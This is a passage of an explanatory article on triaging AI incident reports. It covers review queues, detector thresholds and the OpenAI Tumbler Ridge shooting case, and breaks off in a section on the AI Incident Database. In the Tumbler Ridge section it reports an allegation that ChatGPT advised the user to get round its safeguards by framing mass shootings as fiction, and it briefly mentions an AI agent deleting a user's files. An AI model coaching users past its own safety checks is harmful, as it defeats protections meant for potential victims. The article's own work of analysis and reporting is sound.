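# Scarce expert review in the triage of AI incidents

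## What AI incident triage is and why queues form

AI incident triage is the process of deciding which reports of AI failures and misuse people will review, in what order, and with how much effort. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's failure or misuse contributes to harm or near harm. A report is one account of a possible incident, so ten reports may describe a single event. Triage matters because expert review is scarce. Judging whether a report is real, serious and actionable takes someone who knows fraud, virology or the internals of a particular model, and the number of these experts does not rise when more reports come in.

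AI incident triage is a young practice. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no standard way of classifying AI incidents, which makes it hard to compare triage across organisations. They also found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses, which older high-risk industries collect routinely. At the US standards agency NIST, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, outlined separate guidance for attacks on AI systems and for harm from AI misuse or malfunction, both still at the planning stage in May 2026. Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security, where computer emergency response teams (CERTs) have received reports and coordinated responses for decades.

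### One report, from arrival to closure

Suppose a fraudster clones a woman's voice and uses it to call her father and beg for money. The father goes to his bank to make the transfer, but an employee grows suspicious and stops it. The bank then writes to the company whose software produced the voice.

At the company, someone logs the letter and checks whether other reports concern the same caller. ENISA's *Incident Management guide*, a handbook for CERTs from the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the stages in order as report, registration, triage, resolution, closure and post-analysis. Triage starts with screening, and the first question in ENISA's *Triage and Basic Incident Handling Toolset* (2014), a training exercise, is whether the incident happened at all. A screener with modest training can often answer that by checking whether there is a recording and whether one of the company's accounts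 generated it. Under the *CSIRT Services Framework* from FIRST, the international association of response teams, genuine incidents go forward for handling and false alarms go back to the people who improve detection.

If the letter passes screening, it goes to expert review, where a fraud specialist listens to the audio, reads the account's history and judges whether the same person is working through a list of victims. At escalation, someone with more authority takes over the case and can close the account, call the police or notify a regulator. At closure, the company records its decision and, ideally, replies to the bank. A shortage of specialists delays the case at expert review. If a specialist has to wait three days for permission to close an account, the delay is at escalation, and hiring a second specialist won't shorten it.

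Reviewers vary by organisation. AI companies create much of their own queue through automated detection. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with fingerprints of known material) alongside reports from users. The automated systems produce flags, which are signals that an item may need human attention. Trained staff review the flags, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. The company notifies police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In Futurism, Al-Sibai quoted an earlier company statement that assigned the review to "a small team".

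Editors review every entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, before it is added (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). They can publish or decline a case but cannot close anyone's account. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, uses language models to sort news coverage. Its monitor processes about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and identifies 10 to 30 incidents and hazards, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. At regulators, officials read the reports that the law requires developers to send, which generally cover the most serious incidents and are often due within days of the event. At computer emergency response teams (CERTs), security analysts review the reports. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) ranks accepting reports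 as a response team's most important task.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

A hazard is a condition or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, arrange these as stages. A flaw in a system is a hazard, exposing the flaw to the outside world creates a "situation", and the event that follows is either a near miss or a harm event. They count both near misses and harm events as incidents.

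The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. It classifies anything that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, as an AI hazard.

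The stopped bank transfer shows how the definitions differ. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" and gives almost the same case as an example. When a bank employee interrupts a voice-cloning scam, the event is a near harm and therefore an incident, provided the sources document both the chain of events and the intervention. Under the OECD's definitions, the event is a near miss, and therefore a hazard, because the father kept his money. But Perset and Aranda include psychological harm under health, so if the call left the father badly shaken, someone applying the OECD's definitions could reasonably call it an incident.

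Safeguards can also lead to different classifications. When a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, Atherton and McGregor would usually not record a near harm, because the system contained the problem by itself. The same shutdown could still fit the OECD's broad definition of a hazard.

Such boundaries directly affect workload because they determine what enters the queue and what counts as finished. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that two years after the AI Incident Database opened, its review queue had a backlog of "issues", risks that had not yet produced an event and so did not qualify as incidents. The editors understood these submissions but had no category for them.

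### Choosing what to read first

People who rank reports commonly consider six things: severity, likelihood, urgency, novelty, credibility, and the number of people affected. Severity is how bad the harm is or could be, and likelihood is the chance that it happens or happens again. Urgency is how quickly a decision loses value if it is delayed. Novelty is whether the failure is of a new kind, and credibility is how well the evidence supports the account.

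The criteria for ranking reports, such as severity, credibility and novelty, conflict with each other. An anonymous tip that a chatbot helped someone make a pathogen is high on severity and low on credibility. The hundredth complaint about a billing bot that invents refund rules is neither severe nor new, but it may represent thousands of affected customers. Sidhu and colleagues relay the argument that harms that look insignificant individually can be severe in aggregate, and a reviewer who ranks reports by the severity of single cases will keep missing those harms. Novelty and credibility almost inevitably conflict, because a new kind of failure has no earlier cases to check it against.

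Multiplying severity by likelihood gives a poor guide to who should review a report and when. A flaw with a 1-in-1,000 chance of injuring 10,000 people and a fault that will certainly injure 10 both score 10 expected injuries, but the first may need weeks of specialist investigation, while the second needs an immediate fix.

People order the same list differently. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) asked volunteer moderators on Reddit how they work through the queue of reported posts. Some took posts in the order shown, some put reports from people ahead of reports from software, and others started with whatever seemed most likely to cause immediate harm. Many stressed that clearing the whole queue mattered more than the order, which is sensible when the whole queue can be cleared.

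Organisations also do not always follow their stated priorities. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 and checked five months later which were still online. Twitter had removed violent hate no more often than other hate and, if anything, was least likely to remove the hateful tweets with the most engagement. Because hateful tweets are rare, the tests could detect only large differences and may have missed weak prioritisation.

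### Why queues form before reviewers run out of time

A queue doesn't wait for the day when arrivals exceed capacity. In the simplest model, with one reviewer, the mean time from a report's arrival to its completion is

1 / (capacity − arrivals),

with both measured in reports per day. Take a reviewer who can finish 20 a day.

| Arrivals per day | Share of time busy | Mean time to completion | Average number in hand |
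|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80% | 0.25 days | 4 |
| 19 | 95% | 1 day | 19 |
| 19.8 | 99% | 5 days | 99 |
| 21 | 100% | no stable average | grows by about 1 a day |

Going from 16 arrivals to 19.8 adds less than a quarter to the work but multiplies the delay by twenty, because the reviewer can't save idle time for later. Time unused on a quiet morning is lost, and a busy afternoon creates a backlog that the reviewer can clear only in later spare time. A reviewer who is busy 99 per cent of the time has hardly any spare time to clear it.

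The formula assumes that reports arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary at random (many short, a few very long), and that nobody withdraws a report. It gives long-run averages. If every review took exactly the same time, the wait before review would halve. If reports came in bursts, as they might after a news story, the wait would grow. The wait is shorter with several reviewers sharing one queue than with one reviewer who is equally busy. In all these cases, the wait still climbs steeply near full capacity.

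A long queue is therefore weak evidence that experts are too few. A reviewer who handles 20 reports in an eight-hour day spends 24 minutes on each. If vague or incomplete reports push the average to 25 minutes, capacity falls to 19.2 reports a day. With 19 reports arriving each day, the mean delay then rises from one day to five. Better report forms would fix this as well as another reviewer would. A higher threshold, the level of evidence or severity a case must reach before anyone reviews it, might also fix it.

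Reviewing urgent reports first gets them finished much sooner and delays the others only slightly, as long as few reports are urgent. If 2 of the 19 daily reports are urgent and the reviewer interrupts other work for them, then on the same assumptions the urgent reports take about 27 minutes of working time on average, and the other 17 take 1.11 days instead of 1. The average over all 19 stays the same. But this works only if someone can recognise the urgent reports on sight, and with AI incidents that may itself require an expert.

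Growth is harder to deal with. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output, proves that strengthening review eventually fails if the load grows at a compound rate and capacity grows linearly. In an invented example, arrivals start at 10 a day and grow 5 per cent a month, so they reach a fixed capacity of 20 a day after about 14 months. Doubling capacity to 40 adds another 14 months, and doubling it again to 80 adds 14 more. Halving the growth rate to 2.5 per cent, with capacity still at 20, also moves the date to 28 months, but halving the rate again moves it to 56. The result assumes that growth keeps compounding. No stream of reports grows that way forever, but the assumption may be close enough over a planning period of a few years.

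### Rare dangers and false alarms

Automated detection can also fill the queue with false flags, because dangerous conversations are so rare. If 10 in a million conversations are dangerous, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest will produce 9 true flags and about 1,000 false ones. It will miss the tenth dangerous conversation, so no human will review it. At ten minutes each, the 1,009 flags take 168 hours to review, roughly a month's work for one person, who will find one dangerous conversation in every 112 flags.

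Moving the detector's threshold trades misses against hours. The rates for the higher and lower settings below are illustrative.

| Threshold | Dangerous cases caught | False alarms | Flags | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher (60% caught, 0.01% false alarms) | 6 of 10 | 100 | 106 | 18 hours |
| Middle (90%, 0.1%) | 9 of 10 | 1,000 | 1,009 | 168 hours |
| Lower (100%, 1%) | 10 of 10 | 10,000 | 10,010 | 1,668 hours |

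Lowering the threshold from the higher setting to the middle one lets reviewers find three more dangerous conversations, at about 50 hours of review each. Finding the last one takes 1,500 hours. Whether that time is well spent depends on what the conversation would have led to, which nobody knows when setting the threshold.

The detector's quality matters less here than how rare its target is. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that 0.29 per cent of tweets were hateful, or 2,900 in a million. At the same error rates, 72 per cent of the imaginary detector's flags on Twitter would be correct, compared with under 1 per cent in the example with 10 dangerous conversations.

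Real detectors did much worse than the imaginary one. No threshold that Tonneau and colleagues tried gave both high precision (the share of flags that are right) and high recall (the share of hateful tweets caught). GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, reached high recall only at very low precision. Later models may well do better, but only up to a point, because human annotators agreed only moderately about borderline tweets. The detectors were much better at ranking tweets. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 per cent of scores, so the scores are a good way to decide what a person reads first, though not a basis for automatic removal.

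Flags also miss incidents that the software cannot detect. In one analysis of generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of production incidents. An organisation that tunes its detector but neglects reports from people would miss many of these incidents.

### Speed, depth and coverage

An organisation with a fixed number of reviewer hours can maintain any two of speed, depth and coverage, but not all three. Suppose it has 84 hours for the 1,009 flags, half of what it needs to spend ten minutes on each. It can spend five minutes on every flag and lose depth, or review half of them properly and lose coverage. If it gives every flag ten minutes, it loses speed, because the backlog grows by another 84 hours of work with each new million conversations.

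Five minutes may be enough to spot a threat, but it is far too little time to explain why an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, deleted somebody's files. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that finding the cause takes activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the agent used. Public reports usually lack these, partly because records such as an agent's written reasoning or browser history are sensitive. An expert can't make up for the missing records by spending more time on the report.

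Most organisations ease the trade-off by reviewing in stages. Spending two minutes on each of the 1,009 flags takes 34 hours and leaves 50 hours, enough to spend an hour on each of the 50 cases that look most worrying. This works only if the quick review places the 9 dangerous conversations among those 50.

An organisation can also buy more review hours, up to a point. Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators who read tweets in order of a ranking that combined predicted hatefulness with engagement in the first ten minutes. At the staffing levels Twitter had reported, this prevented only 24.5 per cent of exposure to hate, on average across six languages. Preventing 80 per cent in English would have cost about 1.3 per cent of annual revenue, so in that case the shortage of reviewers was a budget decision. The estimate assumes that moderators are paid 20 dollars an hour, so it carries over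 to AI incidents that a trained generalist can judge, but much less well to those that need a virologist.

### Letting delay into the decision

Research on "learning to defer" studies when software should decide a case itself and when it should pass the case to a person. Most of it assumes that human review is available immediately, with a fixed penalty for each case passed on. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) also models the queue of cases waiting for review. It cites the example of Facebook, which in 2023 had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

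In Lykouris and Weng's model, the software provisionally keeps or removes each new post, decides whether to add it to the review queue, and picks which waiting post a reviewer reads next. Platforms commonly decide what to add to the queue with two fixed thresholds on predicted harm. They remove posts above the upper threshold, keep posts below the lower one, and send the rest to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng find two faults with this approach. Average predicted harm doesn't show how much harm varies within a type of post, and a type that is usually harmless but occasionally terrible may deserve review more than one that is reliably borderline. Fixed thresholds also ignore the length of the queue, so they overload reviewers on busy days and underuse them on quiet ones.

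Their alternative is to admit a post only if the loss that review would avoid exceeds the delay that the post would impose on others. The avoidable loss is the expected harm per period of the better automatic decision (counting wrong removals as harm), multiplied by the number of periods for which people will keep viewing the post. They approximate the delay by the number of similar posts already waiting. If the weight between the two is set to one for simplicity, a post with an expected loss of 0.5 per hour that people will view for another 40 hours has an avoidable loss of 20, and enters the queue if no more than 20 similar posts are waiting. A post with an avoidable loss of 4 enters only if no more than 4 are waiting, so the threshold for human review rises and falls with the backlog.

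The queue-aware rule helps most with posts that stay up a long time. Using software alone, or sending every post to people, causes more loss than an idealised benchmark with the same review capacity, and this excess grows at least in proportion to a post's lifetime. Under the queue-aware rule, it grows only with the square root of the lifetime. Lykouris and Weng also simulated 500,000 periods in which the number of reviewers repeatedly fell from nine to two and recovered. The queue-aware rule stayed close to the benchmark throughout, while five rules that ignored the queue did far worse.

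They also found that the software can keep missing a type of harmful post, because it learns from reviewers' decisions and reviewers see only what it sends them. In another simulation, a version of the rule based only on the benefit of reviewing the current post never sent reviewers any posts of one type, 95 per cent of which were harmful, so it never learned that the type was harmful. They fixed this by reserving one place in the queue for the post whose review would teach the software most. An AI company that reads only its highest-scoring flags runs the same risk, and the obvious precaution is to read a small sample from below the threshold too.

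Some of the model's assumptions fit AI incidents badly. It assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, that the software correctly predicts how long each post will matter, and that harm accumulates at a constant rate while a post is up. A constant rate is reasonable for a hateful tweet that people keep seeing. But a conversation in which someone plans an attack may do no harm for a week and then all of it in an hour, and reviewers can't predict when that will happen.

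## OpenAI's review of violent conversations and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, after she described scenes of gun violence. Employees discussed calling the police, but the company decided not to. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the town and then herself. OpenAI staff had read the flagged conversations months earlier, so the outcome wasn't caused by a backlog of unread reports.

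### The decision in June 2025

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's review in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. According to the letter, an automated system detected the user's account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether the company should refer the account to the police. OpenAI found a violation and closed the account. It did not refer the account to the police because, O'Leary wrote, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

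Most of what the public knows about the debate inside OpenAI comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which The Decoder summarises in *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Van Rootselaar described the violent scenes over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed them. Some took the messages as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to Canadian ministers, McGill University researchers Owen and Hayes (2026) add that the automated system flagged her conversations several times that month.

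A company spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral would have required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", which differs slightly from O'Leary's wording. A person can be a credible risk without having written down a plan, and a reviewer who looks for planning may overlook a user who keeps returning to the same violent scenes. Reviewers in June probably did look for planning. O'Leary described the later criteria as more flexible because they allow for users who never discuss the target, means or timing of an attack.

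Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that people suing OpenAI allege its global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. The allegation fits the Journal's report that some staff wanted to call the police and management refused, but it also names a specific team and a motive, and no court has yet tested either claim.

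### The attack and the second account

Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The Decoder's summary reports at least 25 wounded, while The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports 27. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack.

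She had got around the ban by opening another ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. O'Leary acknowledged that the company already had a system for spotting banned users who come back, and that it had missed her.

OpenAI has since described some of her use in court. ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to a filing reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The company offers these figures as evidence that its product behaved well, but for triage, a long run of refusals on violent topics is itself a warning sign. If many of the refusals came from the second account, OpenAI had a strong signal about a user it had already banned, and nobody linked that signal to the ban.

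According to the filing, ChatGPT changed in autumn 2025, and after a series of cautious replies she complained about the new version and said she would use other AI tools. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. A queue that ranked users by how much alarming activity they generated could therefore have moved her down in the months before the attack.

Reviewers might also have struggled to judge what she wrote. According to The Canadian Press, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. If so, she had learned to write in the form that reviewers find hardest to judge, since novelists and worried students write about shootings too. OpenAI also could not see evidence from elsewhere. The Decoder mentions an allegation that she had simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall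 on the gaming platform Roblox.

### The lawsuits

Survivors, witnesses, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in federal court in California, alleging negligence. The victims and families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attacker. Plaintiffs filed thirty of the cases at the start of September 2026. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed these on OpenAI's walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

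OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases on two grounds. First, it argues in dozens of motions that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Second, it argues that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. California courts have held since the 1970s that a therapist must act when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, but OpenAI says no such special duty applies to chatbot developers. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has made a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where it also says it could not have known what the attacker planned.

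The plaintiffs might lose even if a court held OpenAI to the same duty as a therapist. That duty usually depends on a serious threat against an identifiable person, which is close to what OpenAI was looking for in June 2025 and says it did not find. The plaintiffs would need the court to recognize a broader duty, or evidence that the conversations were more specific than OpenAI has described.

The public may soon be able to judge the conversations. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed and ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. She noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. An unredacted version of OpenAI's "no duty" motion, filed weeks earlier, became public on 7 December. Corley had not yet ruled on whether to dismiss the case.

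A legal duty could discourage a company from reviewing or flagging conversations, depending on when the duty began. If it began when an employee read a conversation, the company could reduce its liability by having employees read fewer of them. If it began with the automated flag, the company would have a reason to tune its detector to flag less. A duty to run a reasonable review process would avoid both problems, but a court would then have to decide what is reasonable with hardly any published standards to consult.

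### How much a shortage of reviewers explains

Nothing public suggests that Van Rootselaar's case waited in a queue. OpenAI reviewed her messages and banned her account in June 2025, the same month she wrote them. A dozen people also discussed the account, which is far more attention than most flags can get.

A shortage of expert reviewers could still have had an indirect effect. If every referral takes hours of investigation, a company has a reason to set a high threshold to keep the queue short. But O'Leary defended the threshold on grounds of users' privacy, and no evidence has emerged that workload influenced it.

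The threshold itself explains much of the decision not to call the police. The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so if "imminent" has its ordinary meaning, the reviewers may have applied the rule correctly. The rule made no provision for a user who was dangerous but not about to act. OpenAI could ban her or call the police. Her case did not meet the threshold for calling the police, and banning her meant that OpenAI could not see what she wrote next unless it found her new account.

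OpenAI required credible and imminent planning before it would pass messages on, and a chat log may never contain evidence of that. Police can find out whether there are guns in a house, and a school may know whether a student has threatened anyone. OpenAI comes close to making this point in its court filings, where it argues that the shooting involves local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. People in those institutions could have added facts to the June messages and judged whether they were a fantasy or a threat, but OpenAI did not pass the messages on because they did not meet its threshold.

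The role of expertise is harder to assess. Content reviewers need training in a policy against violent content to decide that a message breaks it, but few have the separate skill of threat assessment, which is judging whether a particular person is moving towards violence. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts "now" help with difficult cases, which implies that they did not do so routinely in June 2025. An expert might have strengthened the case for calling the police, but some employees who read the messages were alarmed without an expert's help, and their concern reached senior managers.

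The remaining question is who had the final say, and the accounts conflict. If managers applied the written criteria honestly and found them unmet, the criteria were at fault. If safety staff found the criteria met and the global affairs team overruled them, as the plaintiffs allege, better criteria would not have been enough. Internal messages could settle this by showing who made the decision and what reasons they gave. Both explanations could be true, because words such as "credible" leave a lot to judgment, and whoever has the final say in practice sets the threshold.

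AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Violence-Reporting-Failures-May-2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI employees raised alarms about other failures to alert police when users described plans for violence, but the evidence is weak because it comes from unnamed sources. If the report is accurate, the June decision resulted from a general policy, and more reviewers applying that policy would have made more decisions like it.

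### What OpenAI changed

The revised criteria no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to police under these criteria "if it were discovered today". She also promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the automated systems' thresholds.

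The claim about the June account is plausible but easy to make after the attack, because anyone who reads those messages now knows what happened. A fair test would mix them, without names or dates, with messages from a few hundred other banned accounts and ask reviewers to apply the new criteria. The revision would look impressive if they referred Van Rootselaar and 5 others, but much less so if they referred her and 150 others, because OpenAI would then have caught her mainly by referring a great many people.

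O'Leary wrote in late February that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago", which suggests the work began before the attack. If the new criteria were already in force by then, the June account would have met them, but OpenAI may have gone part of the winter without applying them to the closed file. New criteria affect old cases only if someone reviews those cases again. Solomon later asked OpenAI to reassess flagged messages from the previous year, and The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Solomon this was already under way.

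In April 2026 Altman told the town he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. A few days later the company published a fuller description of its review process, which Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* points out did not mention Tumbler Ridge. Reviewers can dismiss a flag, act on a policy violation or pass the case on for closer review. Staff investigate a limited number of cases in more depth, assessing the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI kept "imminent and credible" risk as its test for calling the police. Read literally, "imminent" would still exclude Van Rootselaar, so whether a similar case would be reported depends largely on how flexibly reviewers interpret the word.

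OpenAI has also added measures short of calling the police. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that it could temporarily pause an account after repeated endings. Since July, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's receive an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Such an alert could help in a case like this one, because Corley's ruling describes a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. A parent may also know things that no reviewer can see. But the alert reaches only parents who have linked the accounts, and it puts a heavy burden on a parent who may be in danger. Ending chats early also leaves reviewers with less text to judge.

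All of these promises are voluntary. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would make changes itself if OpenAI did not move quickly, as reported in Daily Sabah's *Canada warns OpenAI to boost safety or face gov't action*. Solomon asked experts from the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new protocols. CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic in Ottawa, describes talks about letting Canadian experts judge which flagged conversations should go to police. It argues for enforceable obligations because OpenAI's promises are not yet a working plan. Outside experts would add expertise and authority, but only for cases that OpenAI's own detectors and reviewers had already picked out.

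### The 200 referrals

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to police and other authorities, or about two a day. The company has hundreds of millions of users, so it referred roughly one user in a million, or fewer. The total alone is not enough to judge whether that is too many or too few. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI also did not break the total down by country or type of threat, or say how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

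The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plans, and it linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so police must have arrested him around 20 June. The referral therefore came before the third quarter began and can't be one of the 200.

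OpenAI publishes more about the requests it receives from governments. It received 10 emergency requests for user data in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data for one. In the first half of 2026 it received 28, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Its referrals in a single quarter outnumber half a year of emergency requests by about seven to one. The two counts measure different things, but the comparison suggests that in urgent cases OpenAI now approaches the authorities much more often than they approach it. The 2025 report lists both the number of requests received and the number granted, and OpenAI could similarly publish how many referrals it made and how many police acted on.

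Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, has published little that can be compared with this. Its transparency pages in 2025 gave numbers for banned accounts, appeals and government requests, and in November 2025 it said it had coordinated with authorities over a hacking campaign that used Claude. Neither disclosure shows how often the company tells police about a user who seems likely to hurt someone.

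### The cost of referring more people

A lower threshold will catch more future attackers and also send police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. Because attackers are so rare, the second group will almost certainly be much larger. How many wrongful referrals are acceptable depends on three things: how likely the user is to attack, how likely a referral is to prevent the attack, and how much worse an attack is than a wrongful referral. Setting aside the cost to police, a referral does more good than harm when

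p × q × M > (1 − p) × W,

where p is the chance that the user would attack, q is the chance that a referral would prevent it, M is the harm of an attack and W is the harm of a wrongful referral.

Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful referral and that police would prevent one in four of the attacks referred to them. Referring a user would then be justified if the chance of an attack were above about 0.4 per cent. At that threshold, OpenAI would refer about 250 harmless users for every real attacker, and about 1,000 for every attack that police prevented. Someone who thinks an attack is 10,000 times as bad would accept ten times as many wrongful referrals. Any threshold implies a judgment about how many wrongful referrals are acceptable to prevent one attack. Under the assumptions here, requiring clear evidence of a plan would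 be far too strict.

The case for a high bar is that W may be larger than it looks. The Brazilian farmer was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He may be guilty, but his lawyer denies it and says OpenAI gave investigators only the man's own messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Seeing what the chatbot suggested can greatly change how a conversation reads. Police who receive only half of it may make a worse decision than OpenAI's reviewers would have, and an innocent person can lose weeks of freedom while police investigate.

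Wrongful referrals also affect people whom OpenAI never refers. People use ChatGPT to write crime fiction, to make sense of the news and to talk about feelings they are ashamed of. If they expect a stranger to read those conversations and perhaps call the police, some will stop, including some who might have responded to a suggestion to seek help. OpenAI has accepted a version of this argument before. It said in September 2025 that it did not refer users at risk of self-harm to police, for privacy reasons, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). But the same person can be a danger both to themselves and to others, as happened in Tumbler Ridge. A reviewer who saw the shooter mainly as a suicidal teenager would have had a reason not to call the police.

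Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questioned in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* how far private companies should have to "work on behalf of the state". An opinion piece summarised in The Gentle Light's *AI needs clearer standards and transparency, not more police reporting* prefers consistent standards and more transparency to a lower threshold for reporting to police. Consistent standards would help users know what to expect, but they would not have helped in June 2025 if they had matched the standard OpenAI already used.

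Police should be able to handle two referrals a day spread over many countries, but a much lower threshold could produce more referrals than they can investigate, especially if other AI companies adopted it too. Officers would then have less time for each referral and be less likely to prevent an attack. If the chance of preventing one fell from one in four to one in twenty, the break-even chance in the example above would rise from 0.4 to 2 per cent. Direct contacts of the kind OpenAI promised Canada reduce delay in passing a case on, but do not reduce the hours needed to investigate it.

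### The numbers that would show whether the threshold works

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. The company has promised "relevant data" and anonymised examples but, as Rijo notes, has not listed the measures it will include. To judge the new threshold, an outsider would need at least these:

| Figure | What it would reveal |
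|---|---|
| Violence flags, and the share that people read | Whether dangerous flags go unread |
| Cases investigated in depth, and days from flag to decision | Whether specialists or managers cause delay |
| Referrals by country and type of threat | Which police forces carry the work |
| Old cases that the revised criteria would now refer | How far the threshold has moved |
| Police findings after each referral | How often OpenAI alarms the authorities needlessly |
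| Later violence by users whom OpenAI flagged but did not refer | How many attackers the threshold misses |

Police findings will be hard to collect because officers have no general duty to tell a company what became of its referral, and may be unable to do so during an investigation. The findings will also be hard to interpret. If police visit a user and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or there may never have been a threat. Counting arrests would not solve this, since police can arrest an innocent person or defuse a real danger without arresting anyone.

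Missed attackers are even harder to count. OpenAI learned of its mistake with Van Rootselaar because the attack made international news. It would be much less likely to hear about a banned user who beat a relative in another country. Mass shootings are also so rare that a threshold could be badly wrong for years before anyone could tell from the statistics.

OpenAI could produce two of the useful figures without relying on police or waiting for another attack. It could give independent threat assessors a random sample of the cases it did not refer to police, and publish how often they would have called the police. It could also publish the result of the reassessment that Altman said was under way in March 2026. The company has the old cases and the new criteria, so it can count how many earlier decisions it would now reverse.

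## How the AI Incident Database reviews submissions

The Tumbler Ridge shooting is also Incident 1375 in the AI Incident Database, the public collection of AI harms. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists it among 109 incidents added between February and April 2026. The database's editors have no access to OpenAI's logs or staff. They work from news stories, court papers and company statements, and record what these sources allege without ruling on whether it is true. Because the editors can't intervene in incidents, a slow decision usually does less damage here than at an AI company, and the bigger danger is that an incident is never added.

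### From report to incident

Each submitted source is a report. An incident is the editors' short account of an event, with a number, a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. Under the October 2026 guide by Atherton and McGregor, an editor enters the report, then decides whether it belongs to an existing incident, supports a new one or describes no incident. If a lawsuit or an apology follows months later, the editor adds it to the original incident as another report.

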